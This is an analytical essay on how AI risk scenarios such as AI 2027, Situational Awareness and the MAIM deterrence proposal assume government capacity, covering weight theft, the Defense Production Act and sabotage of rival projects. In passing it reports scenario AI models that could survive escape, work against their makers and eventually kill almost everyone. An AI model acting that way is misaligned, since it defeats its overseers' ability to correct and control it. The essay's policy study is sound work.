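# Assumptions about state capacity in AI risk scenarios and strategy

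## What state capacity is and how AI scenarios assume it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out a given task, such as collecting a tax, vaccinating a city or guarding a building. Political scientists use the idea to help explain why some countries grow richer or keep the peace better than others. A newer literature on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) includes scenarios, which are narratives of how the coming years might go, and strategies, which are proposals for steering them. Most of these texts give governments a great deal to do, so their value depends partly on whether governments could do it.

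A plan might contain the sentence "the government secures the data centres". Data centres are buildings full of computer chips, and the chips and buildings that companies use to train and run AI models are called compute. Training sets the numbers that make up a model, called its model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and they fit in a file that a thief can take. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, Chinese agents steal about three terabytes of weights from an American company in under two hours, taking them in pieces from some 25 servers.

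To secure the buildings against that, a government needs legal authority over them, and in the United States private companies own them. It also needs guards, counter-intelligence officers and money approved by the legislature. Someone working for the government has to know which machines hold the weights and what normal outgoing traffic looks like, or the theft may be mistaken for a routine update. The agencies involved, which might include a defence ministry, a domestic intelligence service and whichever local authority controls power and construction, have to work together. A scenario that includes those six words assumes all of this.

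Governments may also have little time to act, because many AI scenarios depend on an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, describes the mechanism in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*. Coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research, and progress continues past the human level towards superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. In the scenario, the leading company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month by June 2027, and every week by September. At the June rate, the company would make six years' worth of progress while a government spent six months putting its guards in place.

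### Strong at what?

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example is the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have anyone nearby executed, but has trouble reaching subjects who are out of sight. Modern democracies have less despotic power and more infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot kill opponents or seize their property on a whim, but their tax offices can assess and tax almost everyone's income at source.

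The two kinds of power can even conflict. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. A leader's freedom to give orders is therefore weak evidence that the orders will take effect, which matters for any scenario in which a president or general secretary gets something done just by ordering it.

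Later political scientists mostly built on infrastructural power. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) sets aside despotic power as a feature of political regimes and divides capacity into three parts. Extractive (or fiscal) capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Coercive capacity is the ability to keep order, defend borders and enforce the law. Administrative capacity covers skilled officials, technical competence, record keeping, monitoring and coordination. In the data-centre case, the state needs extractive capacity to pay the bill, coercive capacity to post armed guards at the gate, and administrative capacity to notice weights leaving through a cable. A rich, well-armed state could still have poor administrative capacity.

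There is a decent case for calling one country's state strong and another's weak. Hanson and Sigman combined indicators of all three capacities into yearly scores for countries from 1960 to 2015 and found that the three are strongly interrelated. That makes sense, since tax collection needs records and enforcement, and police and clerks need wages. But a plan depends on a state's capacity for particular tasks, which can differ from its average. Theda Skocpol (1985), in *Bringing the State Back In*, argued that unevenness across policy areas may be one of the most important facts about a state's power. She quoted the political scientist Stephen Krasner on how a state may be able to build an efficient transport network yet be unable to change the structure of its medical system. Her own research with Kenneth Finegold found that the US Department of Agriculture after the First World War had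 administrative resources, planning experience and experts that the rest of a fairly weak federal government lacked. A national score is a reasonable first guess about a task that nobody has looked into, but it loses most of its value once somebody has.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman brings the same argument to the AI debate, objecting to the idea that capacity is a general resource governments can draw on once they are frightened enough. On Friedman's account, China is good at financing infrastructure, directing firms and allocating land and power, but much less suited to independent auditing or truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger legal institutions and private expertise but is less able to direct firms and physical infrastructure quickly. Friedman asserts these profiles without measuring them.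 Still, they suggest checking whether a plan that involves both countries tacitly assumes that each has the other's strengths.

### Able or willing

Political will is leaders' readiness to act and accept the sacrifices involved, as distinct from their ability to succeed. That readiness must last beyond the announcement of a measure. Transparency International's *What is political will?* cites a definition that covers bureaucrats as well as political leaders and includes continuing to accept those sacrifices over time. In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) require a sufficient set of decision makers to intend to support the measure and be committed to that support, though they concede that commitment is hard to determine.

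Observers confuse will with capacity because a lack of either can look the same from outside. If data centres stand unguarded, the government may have been unable to guard them or may never have tried. Hanson and Sigman advise against measuring capacity by a state's effects on society because this confuses a decision not to use power with an inability to use it. Politicians confuse the two as well. SE Gyges's response to *AI 2027* cites an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the American government was capable of pausing AI development. Vance turned to whether China would pause too, which is a reason for not wanting to stop but doesn't establish whether Washington could make its companies stop.

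Will and capacity are not entirely separate. Officials tend to attempt what looks feasible with the means they have, as Skocpol notes, so low capacity can weaken will. Long unwillingness can also lead to inability, because a government that has stayed out of a field for decades has no inspectors in it. As Friedman puts it, "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus," and a government that becomes willing to act still cannot produce inspectors immediately.

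### Speed, competence, secrecy and coherence

Four questions break capacity into parts that evidence can bear on.

A government's speed is how quickly it makes a decision after a credible warning and how quickly that decision then has its effect. When a river gauge shows a flood coming, the mayor may take six hours to order an evacuation, and the buses may take another ten to empty the town. The two delays have different causes, so a more decisive mayor would shorten only the first.

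Competence is how far a government achieves what it has decided to do. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that adopted an AI system to detect fraud. The system correctly flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors went out and confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department now had good information and presumably wanted to catch the fraudsters, but it had no clear process for tracking the flags and acting on them, so follow-up was slow and inconsistent. Administrative processes like this are dull, which makes them easy to leave out of a scenario about the future.

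Secrecy is a government's ability to protect its own information, and its counterpart is the ability to discover what others hide. For example, an education ministry has to keep an exam paper from leaking before the exam and find out afterwards which schools cheated. It may do one well and the other badly, so an author who assumes both abilities needs to argue for both.

Coherence is how far the parts of a government act towards the same end. Skocpol gives the example of transport agencies that each have authority over only one region or one kind of transport. They are unlikely to produce a coordinated national system, however knowledgeable their staff.

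### How an assumption enters a text

An author can present a claim about what governments will manage to do as a forecast, a stipulation or a recommendation, or can assume it without saying so.

The AI Futures Project presents its 2027 scenario as a forecast: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In it, a defence contract requires everyone working on the leading company's models to get a security clearance within two months, and the clearances "arrive quickly enough for most employees". This is a prediction about how fast the government can process clearances, and readers can compare it with how long clearances usually take.

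A stipulation is a condition that the author sets for the sake of the exercise. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lays out five futures for British policymakers, and none includes any policy intervention by the UK government. The office left it out so that departments could add their own policies and test them. A reader who missed that condition might conclude that British officials expect to do nothing while workers lose their jobs to AI and criminals exploit it.

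Recommendations can look just like forecasts, since both may be dated narratives. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a US-China agreement to slow AI progress, and the group introduces it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, said on a Lawfare podcast that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

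Unstated assumptions are the hardest to examine. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement praised the scenario's detail but noted that it seems to depend on American political leaders having adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. A sympathetic reviewer writes in *Plan A by AI 2040* that the plan's broad outlines come close to what "fairly competent governments would do". The plan therefore depends on how many governments are fairly competent at this particular task.

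A forecast is wrong if governments don't do what it predicts. A recommendation can be sound even if governments ignore it, just as advice to quit smoking is sound for a smoker who won't take it. But someone who recommends a policy still has to show that governments could carry it out. Kokotajlo's assumption is fair if it is only that leaders choose the policy, but it goes too far if it also means that whatever governments attempt will work.

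Friedman would allow less than that, arguing that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political transformation on which the policy depends. Friedman reports that the plan's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. The low chance of adoption is a weak objection to a recommendation. The 48 percent figure is more damaging because it concerns what happens after governments agree. An author can reasonably assume that leaders are willing to sign, but assuming that they and their successors will stay willing to pay for a decade takes for granted a large part of what the plan was supposed to establish.

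A text's label also doesn't determine how readers use it. The AI Futures Project stated that its 2027 scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but according to SE Gyges, readers broadly took it as one, and as a cautionary tale about competition with China.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing a policy try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, as a way to expose hidden assumptions. The writer works forward step by step, asking each time what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. If no such scenario can be written, the proposal has a serious problem. Writing one meets only a minimum standard, like submitting the blueprint a building firm needs to bid for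 a contract.

Scrutiny tests a single plan, whereas in scenario planning people explore a range of futures and prepare for each. Scrutiny can show that a proposal such as "democratic, multinational development" is a slogan without content, or that a plan to "beat China" leaves out what the winner does next. The group's example of a policy that misses the problem is legal liability for AI developers. Suppose a company has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, cannot tell whether the system is safe, and has a Chinese competitor two months behind. A liability statute would not affect the company's next decision. The group accepts that liability might still help with other dangers, or at the margin.

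The AI Futures Project's best evidence for the method is a mistake it made while drafting the later scenario. The draft had the United States and China agree to pause before either built a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would need verification, the means by which each side checks that the other complies, and that much of the technology for it did not exist. They added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed their policy priorities to match.

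This method is an incomplete test of state capacity, though, because the equilibrium question is about incentives. It identifies governments that would not want to do their part, but can miss those that want to and can't. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post made a related point, that every concrete scenario depends on unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can override whom, and who complies without enforcement. The group itself warns that writing a scenario can create false confidence, that readers cannot tell which details matter most, and that people rate events they can easily imagine as more likely. Descriptions of government action are especially prone to these problems, because a writer can mention the hiring of a thousand inspectors in one clause without explaining how a government would manage it.

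The remedy is to ask what happens next whenever a scenario has a government act. If the president orders the data centres secured, does an existing law allow it, or do the owners' lawyers get an injunction? Which agency takes the job, and does it employ anyone who has worked on such a system? If it has to borrow the company's engineers, who vets them? The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" addresses some of these questions. In that scenario, most employees get security clearances, but the requirement pushes out some foreigners, people with suspect political views and staff sympathetic to AI safety. One spy still remains and passes algorithmic secrets to Beijing.

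## Scenarios in which governments wake late and then take charge

In AI 2027, the American government starts hunting for spies only after Chinese agents have been inside the leading company for years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a similarly late response a year before AI 2027 was published, in "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected officials to neglect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and then to mobilise on a vast scale. He thought a government project to build AGI would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

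### The Project

Aschenbrenner predicts that this will happen whether or not anyone likes it. He compares it to early 2020, when the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows as Covid spread, and within weeks the country had shut down and approved relief spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. He also cites the atomic bomb. Officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, but later launched the Manhattan Project.

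For AI, he expects a series of shocks to change minds. Someone might show that a model can help novices make biological weapons or can hack critical systems by itself, or Americans might discover how thoroughly Chinese intelligence has infiltrated their AI companies. By around 2026 or 2027, officials would be asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. Instead of being nationalised outright, the companies might more or less "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the government, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

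The government would then have to protect weights and research secrets from Chinese intelligence through strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical security for data centres. It would have to provide a chain of command, so that no chief executive controls what Aschenbrenner expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. Congress would have to find trillions of dollars for chips and power. Diplomats would have to assemble a coalition of democracies and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, and Washington would enforce this non-proliferation regime if necessary. Whoever ran the Project would also have to decide, for example, whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, while intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights.

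The Covid comparison supports only part of this. Relief spending showed that Congress could appropriate money quickly once it was frightened, but that is weak evidence that an agency could run a frontier laboratory or keep Chinese spies out of one. Aschenbrenner himself is "not confident that a government project would be competent". He calls its competence perhaps the most important unsettled question and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it.

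He still prefers the Project because he thinks the alternative is worse. He argues that AI companies have poor security and commercial reasons to race, whereas American institutions have kept the armed forces under control for a very long time. That record is decent evidence about whether a government would abuse superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about whether it could manage the work. He also argues that timing matters, because a government that got involved two years early could run a crash programme on security, while one that got involved at the end would find the weights already stolen.

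### AI 2027 month by month

The governments in the AI Futures Project's scenario are less impressive, at least at first. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

China moves first. In mid-2026 its General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies, starts to nationalise AI research. Over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. China builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, in a Centralized Development Zone that receives more than 80 percent of the country's new AI chips. In late 2026 the Pentagon begins to hire OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research, but its bureaucracy and procurement rules slow progress.

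By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the company's research and might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. OpenBrain keeps the model secret, but Chinese spies know its full abilities, as do about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials: 15 from the White House, ten each from the defence department, the energy department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the US AI Safety Institute.

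In February OpenBrain briefs the executive branch, the only body it thinks can stop it. In a note, the AI Futures Project explains that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. A staffer drafts a memo of options that go as far as full nationalisation. The President listens to advisers from the technology industry and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. Chinese agents then steal Agent-2. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because 40 percent of China's AI compute is already in the zone and cut off from outside networks.

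The White House doesn't grasp how fast events are moving until August. It then tightens chip export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which finally catches the last Chinese spy. Officials draw up plans to seize rival American companies' data centres and to bomb Chinese ones. Chinese diplomats propose arms control, without success.

In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that a newer model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. It instead amends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The scenario then splits into two endings, each decided by a 6–4 committee vote. If the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, the model's successors kill almost everyone in 2030.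 If it votes to slow down, humans stay in control.

Two changed votes would therefore decide whether humanity survives. But the better ending also requires a government that can do far more than it could a year earlier. Within about a month of the vote, the President merges five rival AI projects into OpenBrain. By December, the United States is forcing manufacturers to fit all chips with tamper-resistant controls, including location tracking. Fear and company leaders' cooperation explain some of this, but the scenario doesn't show who writes the chip rules, inspects the factories or deals with the chips already sold.

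### How capable the two texts make their governments

The ratings below describe what each text assumes. *Situational Awareness* has no column for China because the only Chinese capacity Aschenbrenner discusses in any detail is espionage, which he assumes is very good.

| Dimension | United States in *Situational Awareness* | United States in AI 2027 | China in AI 2027 | More capable state in AI 2027 |
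|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Low until about 2026, then very high | Low until August 2027, then high in the slowdown ending | High: begins merging companies in mid-2026 | China, until late 2027 |
| Competence | Left open, though the tasks demand a lot | Medium: vets most staff but fails to sabotage DeepCent | High at concentrating chips and people, low at judging AI safety | China at mobilising; neither at safety before the October vote |
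| Protecting secrets | Low at the companies, high under the Project | Low until the theft, then improving | High: isolates its main data centre | China, until late 2027 |
| Discovering secrets | Medium: learns of thefts afterwards | Medium: catches the last spy after months | High: steals the weights and the design of a later model | China, until August 2027 |
| Coherence | High once companies merge and Congress pays | Medium: the White House acts alone and companies compete | High: one collective under one leadership | China |

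China is still the weaker country in the scenario. It has about a tenth of the world's AI compute in August 2027, and DeepCent remains two months behind. In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders also give in to wishful thinking and adopt a quick safety fix that fails. But the General Secretary's orders mostly take effect. The AI Futures Project allows for a little friction, since some Chinese companies have already bought chips and don't want to give up all their compute, but rival companies are soon sharing algorithms, data and even model weights.

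American leaders, by contrast, have to contend with procurement rules, protesting employees and the threat of lawsuits. Some of this difference is surely real, but the contrast comes close to treating what Mann calls despotic power as infrastructural power. A ruler can merge competing laboratories, but they may still not share what they know. The assumption matters a great deal to the plot because the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running is that DeepCent is two months behind. A less capable Chinese state would have left the committee more time.

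### The political predictions against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. It didn't grade the behaviour of governments, which hardly appear in the scenario's 2025 chapters. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but by early 2026 the AI Futures Project thought the leading American company was at most two months ahead. A smaller lead would make it harder for a government to choose a single company to back.

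The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the original timeline forecasts, compared the scenario's politics with real events in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with the AI company Anthropic in July 2025, more than a year before it hires OpenBrain in the scenario. In February 2026 the two fell out over limits Anthropic placed on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency production law, and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. FutureSearch saw parallels with the scenario, in which officials push out AI safety sympathisers and plan to use the same law.

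The parallels are fairly loose. Officials in AI 2027 remove individual employees from a company they otherwise favour, whereas officials in 2026 tried to exclude a whole company from federal work. The scenario's officials also plan to use the law to move computing power to OpenBrain, while Hegseth wanted to use the same law to change one company's terms of sale. FutureSearch thought OpenAI, which accepted the terms Anthropic had refused, looked more like OpenBrain.

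AI 2027 was more accurate about how the executive branch would work. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials and companies were developing secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing a de facto federal licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In AI 2027, the White House also prefers private arrangements to legislation, but it works mainly through one company's contract, and its Oversight Committee arrives a year later.

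Congress has been as slow as the scenario assumed. In August 2026, one of the bill's advocates was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

Courts have been harder to ignore. By April a federal judge had blocked the designation of Anthropic, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The scenario assumes courts would be too slow to stop an AI company, which neither court was trying to do. But both ruled within about seven months of the dispute's peak, so a president who tried to seize data centres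 could expect a court to rule on the seizure.

There is little evidence on China. FutureSearch noted in April that little had been heard from China and lowered its estimate of the country's importance, but in AI 2027 nationalisation doesn't begin until the middle of the year. An update in the comments on *How did Leopold do*, a 2026 evaluation of Aschenbrenner's predictions, put the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen about three to six months behind the frontier. These models come from separate companies, which suggests that Chinese AI research had not yet merged. But in AI 2027 the companies at first share only ideas and finish their own work, so separate models could still appear early in a merger.

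These models, which anyone can download, also bear on Aschenbrenner's forecast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged that he was clearly wrong to expect open models to fade, and graded his forecast of the Project as unresolved. If a rival can freely obtain a model a few months behind the best, guarding the best weights protects a lead of only a few months. That lead might still be decisive during an intelligence explosion, but if progress is slower, the huge security effort he wants would be harder to justify.

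### The odds of a government-led project

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tried to quantify this in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). They held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Participants made their own estimates, saw each other's reasoning and some historical data, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates.

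Participants had to assume that the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold would be developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and then estimate the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. To count as leading, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and obtain the finished model to use as it wished. Regulating a company closely, or taking over its model afterwards, would not count.

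Participants' median estimates averaged 34 percent, with forecasters averaging 28 percent and policy experts 40 percent. Participants also gave ranges that they were 90 percent confident would contain an ideally informed forecaster's answer, and these averaged 11 to 61 percent. They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of laboratories, at 14 percent, followed by a single private contractor at 9 percent, a government laboratory at 4 percent, nationalisation partway through at 4 percent and legal compulsion at 3 percent.

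The historical data suggested a higher probability. The researchers had collected 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups and calculated how often the government had led. It had led 78 percent of megaprojects but only 23 percent of past AI developments. A simple model that weighted the five groups equally gave a 59 percent chance that the government would lead development of the new system. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but most only slightly. Four thought the system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could set up a project. Another four expected officials to let private companies lead, for example because the officials lacked expertise or believed in markets.

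Eleven people cannot settle such a question, and their wide ranges suggest they were unsure themselves. The strict definition also makes the estimate easy to misread. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's models reach a tenfold speed-up in June 2027, four months before the Oversight Committee exists, so the scenario would probably count as a private project despite its wiretaps, security clearances and soldiers on the security team. The chance of heavy government involvement could be much higher than the 34 percent estimated for government leadership. The estimate also doesn't measure how well the government would do the job.

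There is a good historical case against Aschenbrenner's claim that the Project is inevitable. Armed forces depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet the US government buys most of these from private industry. It guards the last few steps, such as the blueprints of a particular bomber, and does not need to run the power stations. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the state controls so much of their production. AI would be like nuclear weapons if a trained model were a weapon as soon as it left the data centre. It would be more like electricity if a model became militarily useful only after someone added classified data, specialised tools and a plan, all of which defence ministries already know how to protect.

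FutureSearch reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, an ability that needs little adaptation to be dangerous. Anthropic gave only roughly 40 organisations access to the model, but the government did not nationalise the company. A government might want to use such a model, and to veto its release, without wanting to run the company that made it.

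Aschenbrenner's best reply is that model weights, unlike a power station, can be stolen, and he doubts that any private company could hold out against a Chinese intelligence service that had made stealing them its first priority. If he is right, the government should supply guards, vetting and counter-intelligence, but it doesn't follow that officials should decide what gets trained. Defence contractors build secret aircraft under government security rules while remaining private companies, and Aschenbrenner's looser version of the Project resembles that arrangement. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how much government control makes a project a government project.

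### What the Defense Production Act allows

A government needs a legal basis to take more control, and in AI 2027 that basis is the Defense Production Act. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the act to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Its first title lets the President require companies to prioritise government contracts, and officials used it during the Covid pandemic. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for turning the law into a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries, under an ever wider idea of national defence. The Biden administration used it to make AI developers report their safety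 tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). This history supports the view that a determined president could stretch the law further.

The legal basis for Hegseth's threat was contested. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that what the law allows depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities "cut both ways". Requiring a company to serve the Pentagon before its other customers would resemble familiar uses of the law, but requiring it to remove safeguards from its product would be different in kind. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make a private company redesign its product's safety architecture. Some experts told AP that using the law this way would be unprecedented and could bring legal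 challenges.

The threat also drew political opposition. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had meant the law to mobilise industry and not to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim warned that misusing the law would destroy the bipartisan support it depends on. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation. The dispute therefore ended without a court deciding how far the law reaches.

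The administration has other ways to apply pressure. In October 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that didn't cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). The administration might win concessions from a company this way, but closing the company's main project and transferring its computers to a competitor would be a much larger demand.

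In a note to the August 2027 chapter, the AI Futures Project warns that if the chief executives resisted, the seizure would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In the slowdown ending they accept token payments, file no lawsuits and receive positions in the merged project, though their shareholders might still sue. The plan depends little on the law and mostly on five chief executives agreeing within about a month to give up their AGI projects, yet in February 2026 the Pentagon could not get one of them to give up two restrictions in a contract.

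## Deterrence plans that rely on spying and sabotage

A government that struggles to control its own AI companies might still be able to stop a rival's. In AI 2027, American officials draw up plans to bomb Chinese data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a month before that scenario, is built around such threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that has discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

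### The threat and the ladder

These plans are based on the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project either way. They would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, for example by degrading a training run. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down.

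Hendrycks and colleagues claim that rival powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone has announced it, and recommend making it more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, list the measures: agreed escalation ladders, talks about red lines, inspections, and restraint in protecting AI projects against attack.

The descriptive claim is plausible for spying on rivals' technology and attacking their networks, which states already do, but much less plausible for missile strikes. In early 2026, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* observed that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to see a moment of decisive defeat approaching. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is, and puts Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme.

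A government that wanted to carry out the threat would have to complete six steps.

| Step | What the government has to do | Dimension it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find the rival's project and follow its progress | Discovering secrets |
| Judge | Work out whether the project has crossed a line | Discovering secrets, competence |
| Decide | Choose to act before the rival finishes | Speed |
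| Sabotage | Set the project back far enough to matter | Competence, protecting secrets |
| Signal | Make clear why it attacked and what would make it stop | Coherence |
| Control escalation | Keep its own forces and the rival's response within limits | Coherence, speed |

Sabotage tests secrecy because a rival that learned which software flaw an attack would exploit could fix it first.

### Seeing the project and judging it

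The largest data centres are hard to hide, but seeing one from outside doesn't show what its models can do. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that a rival could judge this even if development happened in the open, and they expect underground sites and distributed computing to make it harder. This difficulty is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to such deterrence in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. Intelligence agencies have misjudged foreign weapons programmes that were much easier to define, such as Iraq's.

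Better spies would solve only part of the problem. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software vulnerabilities. They can also extend a model's abilities considerably after the main training run. Even a spy who copied every document in the company would therefore be as uncertain as the developers about what the model will be able to do.

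Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals include transparency measures to improve visibility. In the original strategy, states threaten sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's post, agreed that limited visibility makes it less stable than MAD. The commenter thought the problem was manageable while security remained terrible and frontier data centres remained few, which implies that it will get worse as those conditions change.

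Even if spying succeeds, the government must still decide whether what its spies found justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy instead of assisting human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, reply that a developer could get there by "salami slicing", in steps too small to justify a response. Engineers might let AI systems fix bugs, later design experiments, and eventually choose what to investigate. This has arguably begun. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

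Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threat can deter. But if hackers black out a country, both governments know it has happened and are uncertain only about the response, whereas a rival may not be able to tell whether a recursion has happened.

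### Deciding in time

A recursion would also be a late warning. MIRI thinks it is about the last point at which a government could react, and that it might move too fast for anyone to identify and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if the time proves shorter.

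These plans depend heavily on how quickly governments act. A government confronting something new could plausibly delay for six months, as the White House does in AI 2027. That would leave time to act if a recursion took two years, but not if it took four months.

Deterrence also depends on leaders being willing to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the world regards training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, and note that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930. The comparison helps their critics, because Hiroshima had shown everyone what nuclear weapons did before MAD became accepted. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without such concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They accept that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States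 did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that the agencies below the leaders need little persuasion, because their job is to spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it. That makes espionage and minor cyberattacks likely even under a sceptical president, though a missile strike would still need the president's order.

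### Whether sabotage would work

The Stuxnet worm, a famous success in sabotage, damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI hardware could be more varied and divided among several operators, who could contain an attack by switching off the power. If saboteurs corrupted a training run, the developers could return to the last good copy. Abecassis took part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. He admits that the sample is small.

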